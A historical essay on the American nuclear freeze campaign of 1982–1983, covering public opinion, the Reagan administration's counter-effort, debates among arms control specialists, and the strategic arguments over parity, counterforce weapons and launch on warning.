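In five polls taken during 1983, an average of 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it. Six polls from 1982 had given almost the same result. Support lasted across both years, but it was not necessarily strong or well informed. In a Newsweek poll of March 1982, 60 per cent favoured a freeze, but 43 per cent did not know that the campaign existed. An NBC News/Associated Press poll released in April found that 74 per cent favoured a bilateral freeze, while 56 per cent had not yet formed an opinion of Reagan's disarmament policies.

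The day after the November referendums, the Heritage Foundation argued that because the ballot allowed only a yes or no, many voters had used the question to express a general hope. It cited two decades of surveys in which Americans had consistently opposed any nuclear agreement that would leave the United States behind or rely on the Soviet Union to police itself. The New York Times/CBS poll in which support collapsed when respondents were asked to suppose a Soviet advantage is good evidence for part of this argument, as is a Gallup poll of evangelical Christians summarised in Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues*. Most of the evangelicals approved of Reagan's nuclear arms policies and would also have supported a freeze under the right conditions. On several key questions, between a quarter and a third had no opinion, about ten percentage points more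 than in the general public.

This does not mean that voters had misunderstood the proposal. Forsberg's Call assumed parity and the California measure required verification, so someone who would accept only a mutual, verified halt between equals agreed with the campaign. The disagreement was about whether the two sides were equal and whether a freeze could be verified, and on both questions most people had to rely on what others told them. Reagan told them that the Soviet Union was ahead, but by Peterson's figures his approval rating fell from 60 per cent in the middle of 1981 to 35 per cent by January 1983.

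### The White House organises

Until the end of 1981, the administration worried more about protests in Europe, where NATO planned to station 572 new American missiles, than about protests at home, according to *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*. This changed in March 1982, when Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a freeze resolution in Congress. On 16 March, Reagan told the Oklahoma legislature that a freeze "doesn't go far enough", because he wanted reductions. On 31 March, he told reporters that a freeze would preserve a Soviet "margin of superiority". Peterson argues that Reagan vacillated between these two rival messages. They are logically compatible, since a side that believes it is behind will prefer cuts to a halt, but the first sounded more conciliatory than the second.

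Reagan's staff spent April working out how to respond. On 16 April Red Cavaney, of the White House Office of Public Liaison, warned Michael Deaver, the deputy chief of staff, that the freeze might set off large demonstrations over the summer. He thought it would be "exceedingly difficult" to neutralise the movement completely and advised against deriding its supporters, whose beliefs might have strong moral roots. He proposed that the administration make the issue less intense by working through the media and friendly think tanks. On 22 April William Clark, the National Security Advisor, called for a coordinated strategy across all departments. He wanted officials to meet their critics and avoid becoming antagonists of Billy Graham, forty Catholic bishops "or the Mayor of Pella, Iowa". James Baker, the chief of staff, then put the communications director, David Gergen, in charge of public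 affairs and Clark's deputy, Robert McFarlane, in charge of policy.

McFarlane later described the result in an interview quoted in Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. "We took it as a serious movement," he said, one that could undermine support in Congress for new nuclear weapons and affect the 1984 election. He recalled "a huge effort" run by an interdepartmental group that he chaired. Its members came from the CIA, the Defense and State Departments, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the US Information Agency, and he told them to leave their desks and speak against the freeze around the country. Such a group appears in the historical literature as the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group. In a memo of 28 May, Gergen referred to a Public Affairs Group on Nuclear Issues that he co-chaired with McFarlane. Baker's division of the work may explain the two names.

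Files on the freeze survive from many White House offices. Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze* lists them, including a folder titled "Anti-Nuclear Freeze" that belonged to Edwin Meese, the president's counsellor. But the record has gaps. Archivists withheld a memo from Clark to Baker on the freeze, dated 26 April 1982, as classified national security information, according to a withdrawal sheet in Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021).

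### A change of language

Reagan began to speak differently about nuclear war that spring. "Everybody would be a loser if there is a nuclear war," he said at the press conference of 31 March. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* explained the remarks as an attempt to calm the country after the administration's loose talk of limited nuclear war, and to defuse support for a freeze. Three days later McGeorge Bundy, formerly President Kennedy's national security adviser, and Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, quoted Reagan's sentence back to him when they sent him an advance copy of an article. They had written it with George Kennan and the SALT I negotiator Gerard Smith, and it urged NATO to study a policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

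In a radio address on 17 April, Reagan told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you," and said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought," a line he used repeatedly from then on. Six months earlier he had been speculating about a limited nuclear exchange in Europe. During Ground Zero Week he said that his "heart and soul" were in sympathy with people who talked about the horrors of nuclear war, but he still opposed a freeze and maintained that only he had all the necessary facts.

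The radio address came five days before Clark's memo, so the interdepartmental effort cannot have produced the new language. But some staff soon saw a tactical use for it. James Cicconi, Baker's assistant, argued that the administration would fail to co-opt any significant part of the movement unless it adopted the word "freeze", and that by doing so it could "win the propaganda battle".

### The campaign against the referendums

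Officials denied at the time that the government was running a campaign to defeat the referendums, but Reagan was openly speaking against the freeze. In California in July he said it would leave the country "desperately vulnerable to nuclear blackmail". In August he told a Roman Catholic audience in Hartford, Connecticut, that the movement's ideas were "obsolete" and "sterile". The audience applauded loudly for his remarks on abortion and school prayer but only mildly for his defence of nuclear deterrence.

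Religious voters mattered because Reagan had done well among them in 1980. Cavaney assumed that "virtually all" evangelicals would take the administration's side and suggested enlisting the television preacher Pat Robertson. In fact, evangelicals favoured a freeze by about three to one. Jerry Falwell, whose Moral Majority campaigned for Reagan's policies, ran newspaper advertisements against the "freezeniks", but Billy Graham spoke for the other side.

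In November 1982, 276 Catholic bishops met to debate a draft pastoral letter that called for public resistance to talk of "winnable" nuclear wars. An anonymous memo that circulated in the administration the following month recommended answering them with "THE ABORTION ISSUE", on which they agreed with the president and which might divide them over their priorities. Its writer warned of further losses among Catholic voters, whose support for Republicans had already fallen by seven per cent since 1980. Peterson concludes that the White House adopted a strategy of using such issues to break up the freeze coalition. The memos he cites show that aides proposed this, but in Maar's account officials actually stayed cordial with the bishops and claimed that the letter agreed with administration policy.

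The White House campaign against the freeze was not very effective in 1982, despite McFarlane's "huge effort". Voters approved nearly every freeze measure on the ballot. Peterson judges that the White House failed to carry out Clark's plan successfully before the midterm elections. Three weeks after the elections, Elizabeth Dole, who ran the Office of Public Liaison, was still asking Baker for one person or committee to take charge of the issue. The 1983 polls show that national opinion did not move either.

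### The charge of Soviet direction

As the votes approached, Reagan began to question who was behind the movement. In early October he told a gathering of veterans' groups that the freeze came from "some who want the weakening of America" and were manipulating honest people. At a press conference on 11 November, nine days after the referendums, a reporter asked whether he had evidence of foreign involvement.

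"Yes, there is plenty of evidence," Reagan replied. Clark later sent him a transcript, which survives in the Reagan Library's *Soviet "Active Measures" and the Freeze 11/01/1982-12/31/1982*. Reagan said the overwhelming majority of supporters were sincere, but that there was "no question about foreign agents" sent to help instigate some of the big demonstrations, including the one in New York, and to "help create and keep such a movement going". When reporters challenged him, he cited two Reader's Digest articles and a House Intelligence Committee report.

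His staff then looked for better support in the committee's hearings. On 8 January 1983 Clark sent him extracts from the testimony of Edward O'Malley, the FBI's assistant director for intelligence. O'Malley had described the World Peace Council as the largest Soviet front organisation. Members of the American Communist Party, which received secret Soviet money, had set up an American branch in 1979 and held its key posts. These bodies had been active in planning the June rally. KGB officers had also asked contacts in the peace movement to report on meetings, help plan demonstrations and hand out leaflets. Kenneth deGraffenreid, the aide who prepared the extracts, thought they fully supported what the president had said.

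Soviet agencies were clearly trying to influence the American peace movement, and they had some part in organising one very large event, a rally in New York. But O'Malley also said, in a passage that Clark included, that he would not attribute the large turnout to the Communist groups. Wittner recounts that Edward Boland, the Democrat who chaired the committee, cited FBI and CIA officials who had no evidence that Moscow was running the freeze movement. The FBI's own report, declassified in March 1983, confirmed that Moscow did not directly control or manipulate it. Soviet involvement in planning the New York rally also does not explain the 159 Vermont town meetings.

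Reagan stood by the charge in December, saying that the World Peace Council was the "originating organization" and that Brezhnev had been the first to propose a freeze, on 21 February 1981. By that date, Forsberg's Call had been in print for ten months and three Massachusetts districts had voted for it. The Senate had asked for something similar in 1970.

Reagan made a better argument against the freeze on 8 March 1983, in the Orlando speech to the National Association of Evangelicals in which he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". He said he would agree to a freeze "if only we could freeze the Soviets' global desires". He argued that freezing the arsenals at their current levels would leave Moscow with no incentive to negotiate seriously about reducing them.

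## Arms control specialists divide over the freeze, 1982–1983

Reagan's officials opposed the freeze because it would stop weapons they wanted to build. The specialists who had made and defended the SALT treaties had a harder decision. Many of them agreed with Forsberg that the two sides were roughly equal and that counterforce weapons were dangerous, but she had based her proposal on the claim that their method had failed.

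Arms control specialists never agreed on whether to support the freeze. The National Academies survey of 1985 describes four groups. Some endorsed the freeze outright. Some doubted that it would work but endorsed it to push Reagan back into negotiations. Some backed it while proposing partial freezes, which they expected to be easier to negotiate. The rest opposed it, mainly because they thought it would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, which was already signed. The survey does not name the people in each group, and several specialists fit more than one.

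### Endorsement and pressure

The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) records that the Federation, a lobby of about 5,000 scientists and engineers, endorsed the freeze "in principle" on 3 January 1982, two months before Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution. Some members of Congress then declined to support the resolution because they thought a freeze unworkable. The Federation responded by printing the names of twenty people with arms control experience who had endorsed it.

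Paul Warnke, the former chief SALT negotiator, was on the list, and so was William Colby, the former CIA director. Hans Bethe had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the wartime bomb project. Herbert York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory and had negotiated for Carter on a nuclear test ban. Morton Halperin, who had written the standard account of arms control with Thomas Schelling in 1961, also endorsed the resolution. (Forsberg was on the list too, as were the Federation's own chairman and director, so not all twenty were independent witnesses.)

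These endorsers had committed to less than Forsberg's rules required. The resolution asked the two governments to "decide when and how" to achieve a freeze, and an experienced negotiator could agree to that while expecting most of the details to change. Some endorsers went further. In January 1983 Feiveson and Frank von Hippel, the Federation's chairman, argued in *Physics Today* that the deployment of weapons suited to a first strike had to stop at once.

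Specialists who endorsed the freeze only to pressure Reagan had good reason not to say so. The Federation's April editorial came closest to admitting this motive. It predicted that the prospect of a freeze would be enough to encourage both sides to keep to SALT II, and that legislators who opposed the freeze might lose votes, as those who opposed the anti-abortion movement had. It added that arms controllers would have to "scramble to catch up" with what the public was now willing to support.

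Others did not want a freeze but saw that public pressure could work. In early 1982 Steven Miller, assistant director of Harvard's centre for science and international affairs, wrote in *The Freeze Debate Heats Up* that pressure at home and abroad might well change the administration's approach. Protests in Europe had already forced an early start to the talks on intermediate-range missiles there, and Miller expected that similar pressure could push the White House into strategic talks, perhaps before it was ready. On 31 May Reagan announced that such talks, now called START, would open in June, and he promised not to undercut SALT II.

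Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor who had worked on proliferation in Carter's State Department, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Experts on Nuclear Politics* that the Reagan administration had dropped its two original conditions for arms control. It had said that it would rebuild American forces before negotiating, and that any agreement would depend on Soviet behaviour in places such as Afghanistan and Poland. Nye called Reagan the "father of the nuclear freeze movement" because his talk of usable nuclear weapons had frightened people. But in the same conversation Nye supported the broad outline of Reagan's modernisation, which a comprehensive freeze would have stopped.

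### The objection about time

Specialists who opposed the freeze could point to SALT II, which had taken more than six years to negotiate and covered far less than a comprehensive freeze would. According to the National Academies, the critics identified several problems that even the freeze's supporters had not worked out, including how to treat dual-capable aircraft, where to draw the line between repairing a weapon and replacing it, and which tests to ban.

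The SALT II negotiators had struggled to decide which aircraft counted as heavy bombers. They needed elaborate rules for the Bear and Bison, which the Soviet Union used for reconnaissance and naval missions as well as strategic bombing, and they argued at length about whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber at all. Under a freeze, negotiators would have to answer similar questions about every type of fighter-bomber on both sides, and both countries would go on building weapons while they talked.

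The critics concluded that ratifying SALT II, or an updated version of it, would be better. That treaty required real Soviet reductions, while a freeze would leave reductions for later. They also feared that the campaign would raise hopes of a quick agreement and so weaken public support for the limited treaties that governments could conclude. Harold Lewis, a physicist writing in the same issue of *Physics Today* as Feiveson and von Hippel, compared the freeze to laetrile, a quack cancer remedy. In his view, neither did much harm unless people relied on it instead of proper treatment. Senator Charles Mathias, a Maryland Republican who supported arms control, said he did not oppose the freeze but it might well impede "getting that job done". He introduced a resolution calling for strategic talks to begin.

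The freeze campaign could hardly draw effort away from ratifying SALT II, because nobody was about to ratify it. As of December 1982, the Senate had still not taken the treaty up again (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Reagan's administration had come into office highly critical of the treaty, and the president did not want it ratified. The fear of distraction would have mattered more if a Democrat had won in 1984 and had to decide which agreement to pursue first.

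The objection about negotiating time is more serious. Forsberg's campaign replied that negotiators had already done much of the work in the SALT II and test ban talks, and that a total ban needs fewer definitions than a partial one. If a treaty allows each side some new missiles, its drafters must say what counts as new and how many each side may have, but they can skip most of that if it allows none. Warnke argued in September 1982, for example, that a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests raises many more questions than a limit of zero.

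This works well for nuclear explosions, but Forsberg's freeze had exceptions, and each exception makes definitions necessary again. Christopher Paine and Thomas Karas, two staff members of the Federation of American Scientists, ran into this problem when they sketched a model treaty in the Federation's *Verification of a Freeze* (1982). They wanted to allow the upkeep of old missiles and ban new ones, so they had to borrow SALT II's method of limiting the percentage by which a missile's size and performance could change. They thought it politically impossible to stop the modernisation of aircraft and ships that also carried conventional weapons, so they froze only their numbers and nuclear payloads. A navy could move existing warheads from carrier aircraft to cruise missiles on submarines at agreed exchange rates.

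Paine and Karas also proposed closing the final assembly plants for missiles while letting factories go on making components. In its introduction, the Federation asked what the "real meaning" of that would be, a kind of question that would have been familiar to veterans of SALT, but did not answer it.

### The hearings of September 1982

The Federation of American Scientists put these problems to a panel on 21 and 22 September 1982, in a Senate office building. Its director, Jeremy Stone, said that the public's interest obliged specialists to give the freeze far more attention than they had. He had chosen questioners for their knowledge rather than their views on the freeze, and most did not belong to the Federation. Alton Frye chaired the panel, which included Carl Duckett, Adrian Fisher, von Hippel and Dimitri Simes, a Soviet-born political scientist at Johns Hopkins University. They questioned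 Forsberg, Richard Garwin, Warnke and Robert Dean, a State Department official who spoke for the administration. The excerpts published in the Federation's newsletter give a good idea of where they disagreed.

Duckett, who had run science and technology at the CIA, began by asking Forsberg what she meant by "production of nuclear weapons". The phrase could mean assembling a finished bomb or manufacturing the many hundreds of components that go into one. Forsberg limited it to the fissile material, the nuclear parts and final assembly. That left most ordinary components unrestricted, which was sensible because many of them have other uses.

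Duckett then pointed out that the two sides would need to establish how much nuclear material they already had. He knew of no clear understanding of the quantities and suspected this would be one of the most critical problems. He also could not see how a treaty could limit missile accuracy without severely restricting space programmes, which use similar guidance systems. Forsberg suggested placing observers at routine missile maintenance. She added that she knew of no coming advance that would significantly change the military balance.

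They agreed that a term of five to ten years made the problem easier. Duckett still worried about breakout, since engineers might perfect a guidance system on space rockets and then fit it to missiles within months. He admitted that he knew no certain way to guard against this, but he did not think it was a reason to stop considering a freeze.

Garwin, the IBM physicist and government adviser, was sceptical of both new weapons and the comprehensive freeze. He told Fisher that the United States could already do everything it really wanted to do with nuclear weapons, and that a test ban would give Soviet weapons scientists no advantage. But he opposed banning missile flights. He explained that missiles are complicated and someone has to fire one occasionally to be sure that it works. If a treaty banned military launches, he said, engineers would make military rockets more like satellite launchers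 and test them as such.

Simes asked whether a comprehensive freeze would be unfeasible even if goodwill suddenly appeared in Washington and Moscow. "Unfeasible because we have not done the studies already," Garwin replied. He thought that the American studies would take about two years and that the two countries should do them jointly.

Von Hippel then asked whether governments could start with the pieces that already existed, combining SALT II, a comprehensive test ban and a cutoff in fissile material into an initial freeze. They could then spend Garwin's two years studying what to add. Garwin agreed that this was technically feasible. He said governments could finish, sign and ratify such agreements in a couple of months if they wished.

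That was optimistic, since Paine and Karas had reported the same month that at least half the details of the test ban's inspection arrangements remained unsettled. But Garwin's answer shows that his objection was narrow. He thought nobody could negotiate a complete halt in 1982, but that a smaller one mainly lacked political pressure, which the freeze campaign was supplying.

Garwin also warned about deadlines. If a treaty stops deployment for a fixed term, he argued, both sides will manufacture weapons in the meantime. If it also stops manufacture, they will develop new designs. When the term ends, they will be under almost irresistible pressure to deploy what they have prepared rather than renew the agreement or cut their forces.

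Garwin's expectation that a deadline would encourage preparations for a new arms race directly challenged the Federation, which had proposed in April that the freeze should be a "negotiator's pause" of about five years. Both governments would stop first and settle the hardest questions later. The Federation argued that existing bombers and missiles would last five years without replacement, so negotiators would not need a complete set of replacement rules before the freeze began. It also expected that Soviet air defences and submarine-hunting would not improve enough in that time to matter much, and that the approaching deadline would press both governments to agree on reductions and extend the freeze.

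When SALT I's five-year Interim Agreement expired before SALT II was ready, both governments announced that they would keep observing it, and neither rushed to build more launchers. This is only partial evidence against Garwin, because SALT I had let both sides modernise throughout the five years, so they had not built up a stock of new designs to produce when it ended. He may have been right about a stricter agreement.

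Warnke's testimony made the freeze sound much less radical. He supported it completely, calling it the logical goal of strategic arms talks, and denied that it was a "magical alternative" to hard, step-by-step negotiation. In his view, the two sides would have to stop adding weapons before they could reduce them. He rejected the argument that Moscow would bargain seriously only if the United States was building up. In his experience, and in Gerard Smith's during SALT I, a negotiator gained more from the ability to build a weapon than from having built it. He also thought Moscow would reject deep cuts in its heaviest missiles unless American weapons were also under negotiation, which he saw as a reason to favor a freeze on everything.

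But Warnke, the most senior SALT negotiator on the Federation's list of endorsers, had a looser version of the freeze than Forsberg's and treated it as guidance for the next round of SALT. He would have let the United States substitute Trident I submarine missiles for land-based ones as the overall ceilings came down, though he preferred a ban on the newer Trident II. Negotiators would start by presuming against new missiles and decide such cases as they went along.

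Dean defended the administration's policy of building new weapons while seeking agreements. Like Reagan, he objected that a freeze would preserve the current military balance. Von Hippel asked him about the claim that the MX and the new missiles for Europe would press Moscow to negotiate, and whether the United States would cancel them if the Soviet Union accepted the American proposals. Dean said that the president considered everything negotiable, but that there was an "objective need" to modernise and that keeping a land-based force was a reason to deploy the MX. This weakened his case for using the missile in bargaining, since Moscow had little incentive to make concessions over a weapon Washington intended to build anyway.

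Duckett spoke last in the published excerpts. He said he had arrived biased against the freeze, based on very little knowledge, because it sounded too simple and too easy. After two days, he thought that responsible people supported some version of it and that several of the ideas called a freeze had great merit. He no longer thought specialists should treat "freeze" as a bad word, though he had not endorsed Forsberg's proposal.

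### Attempts at a compromise

The Federation of American Scientists spent the following months trying to join the freeze to SALT II. Its June 1982 newsletter had cited Carter's proposal to Brezhnev at Vienna in 1979 to shrink all of SALT II's limits by 5 per cent a year. Its second set of hearings, titled "Freeze SALT II and Shrink", took up the same approach, in which SALT II would supply the first stage of a freeze and then a schedule of reductions. In *The Freeze & Global Development*, the Federation also claimed to be the source of a compromise between the freeze, SALT II and Reagan's plan. Specialists who thought the freeze a distraction from SALT II could support such a compromise without changing their minds about the treaty.

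A third set of hearings, in March 1983, began to provide the kind of study Garwin had found missing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Going Beyond a Minimal Freeze* (1983), von Hippel and Anthony Fainberg of Brookhaven National Laboratory agreed that governments could stop making fissile material, but disagreed about how much that would achieve. Fainberg pointed out that if each side kept many tons in store, it could still make new warheads from it. He suggested that each year the two governments give a large part of their stocks to an international or joint authority. When William Hyland of the Carnegie Endowment asked whether the production cutoff was vital to a freeze, Fainberg said he did not think so and described it as a backup to limits on deployment, although Forsberg had made it one of the main parts of her proposal.

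Specialists and campaigners were drifting apart. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control*, much of the arms control community viewed the movement with scepticism and insisted that a freeze would take many years at best. The timing mattered to the campaign because the hope of quick, visible results kept its volunteers going. The Academy, whose journal had published the early essays on arms control in 1960, held a conference for both groups from 13 to 15 January 1983. It also invited government officials and leaders of public interest groups, hoping that the participants could resolve some differences and agree on what work to do next.

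### Harvard's answer

Harvard's president, Derek Bok, announced in June 1982 that the university would help educate the public with an objective report on nuclear issues. Five professors, including Nye, Stanley Hoffmann and Samuel Huntington, wrote it with Scott Sagan, a doctoral student. It appeared in June 1983 as *Living with Nuclear Weapons*. Chuck Lane reported in *Ivy Students, Faculty Split on Nukes* that Bok admitted in his foreword that the book was not what he had envisaged. The group had found they could not leave out their opinions without making the book bland, and Hoffmann said they could not leave readers "dangling".

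They concluded that deterrence could keep the peace if governments combined it with arms control talks and a cautious détente. They saw practical difficulties in both the freeze and Reagan's START proposals, and suggested that serious efforts at "various partial freezes" might lead to a less dangerous future. A comprehensive freeze would have stopped the new NATO missiles in Europe, the B-1 bomber and the MX. They backed the NATO missiles, opposed the B-1, and could not agree on the MX.

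Everett Mendelsohn, a Harvard historian of science and an advocate of disarmament, called the book thoughtful but complained that it gave the language of nuclear strategy "the Harvard imprimatur". He would have preferred a book on how to get rid of the bomb. He objected to the authority Harvard's name gave the book as much as to its content, since readers might take the views of six people as the university's findings. Bok's promise of an objective report had made that misreading more likely.

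David Cleary (1984) was much harsher in *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, a review for a peace movement newspaper. He called the book a defence of the nuclear status quo and thought its authors presumptuous for assuming that the public was uninformed. He also objected that they would not endorse even a bilateral, verifiable freeze. That accurately describes their view of a comprehensive freeze, but he did not mention the partial freezes they recommended. He did credit them with accepting rough parity and rejecting Reagan's rhetoric of "peace through strength".

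### Were they defending their profession?

Such complaints reflected a suspicion that specialists resisted the freeze because it threatened their position. Kennedy asked at a forum he held in March 1982 whether these matters should be left to the experts, and one witness answered, "The experts have gotten us where we are." George Ball, a former under secretary of state, complained at the same forum about the "logic-chopping" of theoreticians. He wanted governments to cut their arsenals by fixed percentages, as they did with tariffs.

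Some of the evidence supports the suspicion. Garwin proposed to address the freeze's problems with two years of government-funded research, which specialists like him would carry out. Harvard responded to a mass movement by asking a few specialists to instruct the public, and by Cleary's count four of the six authors had served in American administrations. The critics also argued that a freeze would be slow to negotiate because past agreements had been, although the subject's complexity was only one reason for those delays.

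Warnke testified that Soviet negotiators had given way on all three major problems in the test ban talks by the end of 1977. He thought the remaining obstacles could have been overcome, but there was "not sufficient enthusiasm for arms control". The Carter administration never proposed a cutoff in fissile material, because its members could not agree to support one. Warnke thought plans for thousands of cruise missile warheads were part of the reason, since a government that intends to build them cannot stop making the material. If he was right, some of the delay that specialists blamed on technical difficulty came from their own government's weapons plans, and a movement that changed those plans could have shortened the negotiations.

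Professional interest does not explain who took which side. Warnke had more of his career invested in SALT than almost anyone, yet he endorsed the freeze. Fifth Estate, which dismissed him as an "arms control bureaucrat", reported that he and Colby spoke at a freeze rally in Washington. Garwin doubted that a comprehensive freeze was feasible, but he did not want to protect the new weapons it would stop.

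Specialists had proposed freezes themselves. Adrian Fisher, who questioned Forsberg's supporters and critics in 1982, had presented the American freeze proposal of 1964 at Geneva. In 1969 Gerard Smith, then director of the arms control agency, considered opening the SALT negotiations with a plan called "Stop Where We Are". Sidney Graybeal, an official at the agency, had suggested that both sides halt their strategic construction programmes instead of working out agreed levels. Smith thought this was the best way to begin, and that the United States could move on to something more modest if Moscow refused. Both proposals show that specialists could see the attraction of a simple halt, but they were narrower than Forsberg's and came from inside the government, so they do not show that specialists would welcome the idea from an outsider.

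Specialists also disagreed about what made nuclear weapons dangerous. In the Crimson's 1982 discussion, the Harvard political scientist Michael Mandelbaum said that continuing the arms race "hasn't really been all that dangerous" and had merely been a moderate expense. Someone who believed this had little reason to stop everything at once. Nye worried about forces that a government might use early in a crisis for fear of losing them, so he wanted new ones that were less vulnerable in their bases. Forsberg shared this fear, but it was her main reason for wanting to stop the new weapons.

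## Whether a freeze would have made nuclear war less likely

Nye and Forsberg disagreed about whether a government that feared losing its missiles needed missiles that were harder to destroy or a halt to the weapons that threatened them. Much of the strategic argument about the freeze was over this question.

Reagan's officials argued against a freeze on the grounds that the Soviet Union was ahead. Other critics, including some who had supported SALT, accepted that the two sides' forces were about equal, but thought equal forces could still be unstable if important weapons on both sides were easy to destroy. Proof of parity would have answered the officials but not these critics.

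### Who was ahead

In April 1982 the Federation of American Scientists counted about 9,000 American strategic warheads against 7,000 Soviet ones. That November the Heritage Foundation counted 9,000 against 7,500 and still concluded that the Soviet Union was ahead, because it gave more weight to other measures. The warhead figures in the table are from Feiveson and von Hippel's *The freeze and the counterforce race*, and the last three rows are from the Heritage Foundation.

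| Measure, about 1982 | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| All strategic warheads | 9,378 | 8,029 |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | 2,152 | 5,158 |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | 4,656 | 2,558 |
| Weapons on bombers | 2,570 | 313 |
| Missile launchers and bombers | 1,948 | 3,222 |
| Missile throw-weight (million pounds) | 3.3 | 12.0 |
| Equivalent megatons | 2,107 | 8,440 |

The Soviet Union had concentrated on large land-based missiles, while the United States had spread its warheads across submarines and bombers. Supporters of the freeze therefore compared the two arsenals by number of warheads, while critics compared them by number of launchers and the weight their missiles could carry.

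In a statement printed beside Lewis's article in *Physics Today*, State Department official Robert Dean cited the numbers of systems and missiles as evidence of Soviet superiority. But in defending Reagan's START proposal, he wrote that warheads were a much more relevant measure than launchers, which made the critics' choice of measure awkward. He acknowledged that the United States had traditionally led in warheads, though he expected the Soviet Union to catch up soon.

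The Soviet lead in throw-weight mattered largely because bigger missiles can carry more warheads, and a freeze would have stopped the Soviet Union from adding them.

"Equivalent megatons" measure how large an area a force could devastate. The area destroyed grows more slowly than explosive yield, so a warhead of one-eighth of a megaton counts as a quarter of an equivalent megaton. The Heritage Foundation found a Soviet lead of four to one by this measure. It noted that formulas that discount very large warheads, whose blast extends beyond the edge of most cities, would give different results. Feiveson and von Hippel calculated the blast area directly and got 1.67 million square kilometres for the Soviet force and 965,000 for the American one, a Soviet lead of 1.7 to one. Applied to their yield estimates, the equivalent-megaton formula gives about 2,100 for the American missiles alone, so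 the Foundation's figure may have left out American bombers.

Forsberg told reporters that each side had advantages in particular weapons, and according to the Texas Observer (1982) she called the administration's account "selective to the point of distortion". Both she and the officials were choosing examples from the same inventory, so it is more useful to ask what the Soviet lead would have let Moscow do.

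Supporters often said that each side had many times the weapons it needed to destroy the other. The Heritage Foundation replied that the force left after a first strike mattered more, because the United States would fire only after absorbing one. It said such a strike would destroy most of the country's land-based missiles, almost half its missile submarines and a majority of its bombers.

Feiveson and von Hippel estimated how much of the American nuclear force would survive a Soviet first strike. They assumed that the Soviet Union would strike during a crisis, with American forces on alert, and destroy 80 per cent of the silos it attacked, every submarine in port and every bomber not on alert. In that case, the United States would still have about 2,000 equivalent megatons. A surprise attack in peacetime would leave it more than 1,000. The Defense Department had estimated in the late 1960s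 that 200 equivalent megatons would destroy 72 per cent of Soviet industry.

Paul Nitze, who had worked on SALT and by 1983 was negotiating for Reagan on missiles in Europe, had told the Senate in 1979 that even this might not be enough. He described a scenario in which Soviet authorities had moved four-fifths of the urban population to the countryside and sheltered it from fallout. Feiveson and von Hippel pointed out that he did not explain how those people would live after the economy was destroyed. The officials were right that the Soviet Union led in several categories, but they did not show that it could strike first and escape ruin.

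### Counterforce and launch on warning

Suppose a missile carries ten warheads and an attacker aims two at each enemy silo, in case one fails or misses. One missile then threatens five silos. If each silo holds a missile with ten warheads, the attacker has used ten warheads to threaten fifty. When every missile carried one warhead, the attacker would have used two missiles for each one destroyed, so striking first would have left the attacker worse off.

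The result depends heavily on accuracy. Feiveson and von Hippel used a standard model in which warheads scatter around their target in a bell curve. If *r* is the distance within which an explosion destroys the silo and *m* is the median miss distance, the chance that one warhead succeeds is

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(r/m)^2}$$

When a warhead's lethal distance equals its typical miss distance, it has a 50 per cent chance of destroying its target, and two warheads have a 75 per cent chance between them. If engineers halve the miss distance, a single warhead has a 94 per cent chance. To get the same improvement by increasing the yield, they would need a warhead eight times as powerful, because the lethal distance grows only with the cube root of the yield. This is why Forsberg wanted to stop missile testing as well as production.

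The administration planned 100 MX missiles with ten warheads each, enough to threaten 500 of about 1,400 Soviet silos with two warheads apiece. The United States already had 2,100 warheads on its Minuteman missiles, or one and a half per Soviet silo, and the MX would raise the total to 3,100, slightly more than two per silo. The administration also planned thousands of accurate warheads for the Trident II submarine missile, several thousand for cruise missiles, and 108 Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within ten minutes.

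These weapons would have hurt the Soviet Union more than equivalent Soviet weapons hurt the United States. About two-thirds of Soviet strategic warheads were in silos, compared with a quarter of American ones. Soviet bombers were not normally on alert, and only about 15 per cent of Soviet missile submarines were usually at sea.

A government that fears an attack on its missile silos can adopt launch on warning, which means firing its missiles when radars or satellites report an attack, before the incoming warheads land. The policy is cheap and has a reasonable logic. As Science for the People's *‘Launch On Warning’* explains, an enemy has little reason to waste missiles on silos that will be empty when they arrive. The danger is a false alarm, which Forsberg had warned about, because leaders would have only minutes to decide whether an attack was real. Herbert York had warned that either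 a machine would make the decision or a president would carry out orders an analyst had written years before.

The Carter administration knew about this risk when it sought money for the MX. Its 1980 report to Congress called launch on warning perhaps the cheapest Soviet response to American counterforce weapons and potentially the most dangerous. The report also recognised that in an extreme crisis Soviet leaders might see advantages in striking first.

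Feiveson and von Hippel argued that governments should stop counterforce weapons first. In their view, each side in 1983 could still retaliate after the worst attack the other could make, so neither had been pushed into a policy of launching on warning. New counterforce weapons would either threaten the other side's ability to retaliate enough to provoke desperate measures, or fail to do so and waste money.

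Officials said they wanted counterforce weapons for retaliation, to destroy missiles the Soviet Union had held back from its first strike. Feiveson and von Hippel thought this would almost certainly fail, since a country that had just launched a nuclear attack would be more prepared than ever to fire its remaining missiles on warning. The weapons could work only if their owner fired first, and even then the chance was very small.

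American officials had another reason for wanting weapons that could destroy military targets. The United States had long threatened to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union invaded Western Europe. Once Moscow could destroy American cities, the threat to destroy Soviet ones became hard to believe, and a threat to attack military targets seemed more believable. General Lew Allen, then head of the Air Force, told senators he feared that the vulnerability of American silos would give Soviet leaders the confidence to be more "adventuresome" around the world, though it would perhaps not invite a first strike.

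Supporters of the freeze mostly asked how a crisis might turn into a nuclear war, while Allen asked how often Moscow would risk a crisis. A freeze could have made crises more frequent even as it made each one less likely to end in nuclear war. Allen's concern is hard to test because it depends on how Soviet leaders would have interpreted a difference in missile accuracy that left their cities as exposed as before. The pressure to fire early follows much more directly from flight times and the number of warheads aimed at each silo.

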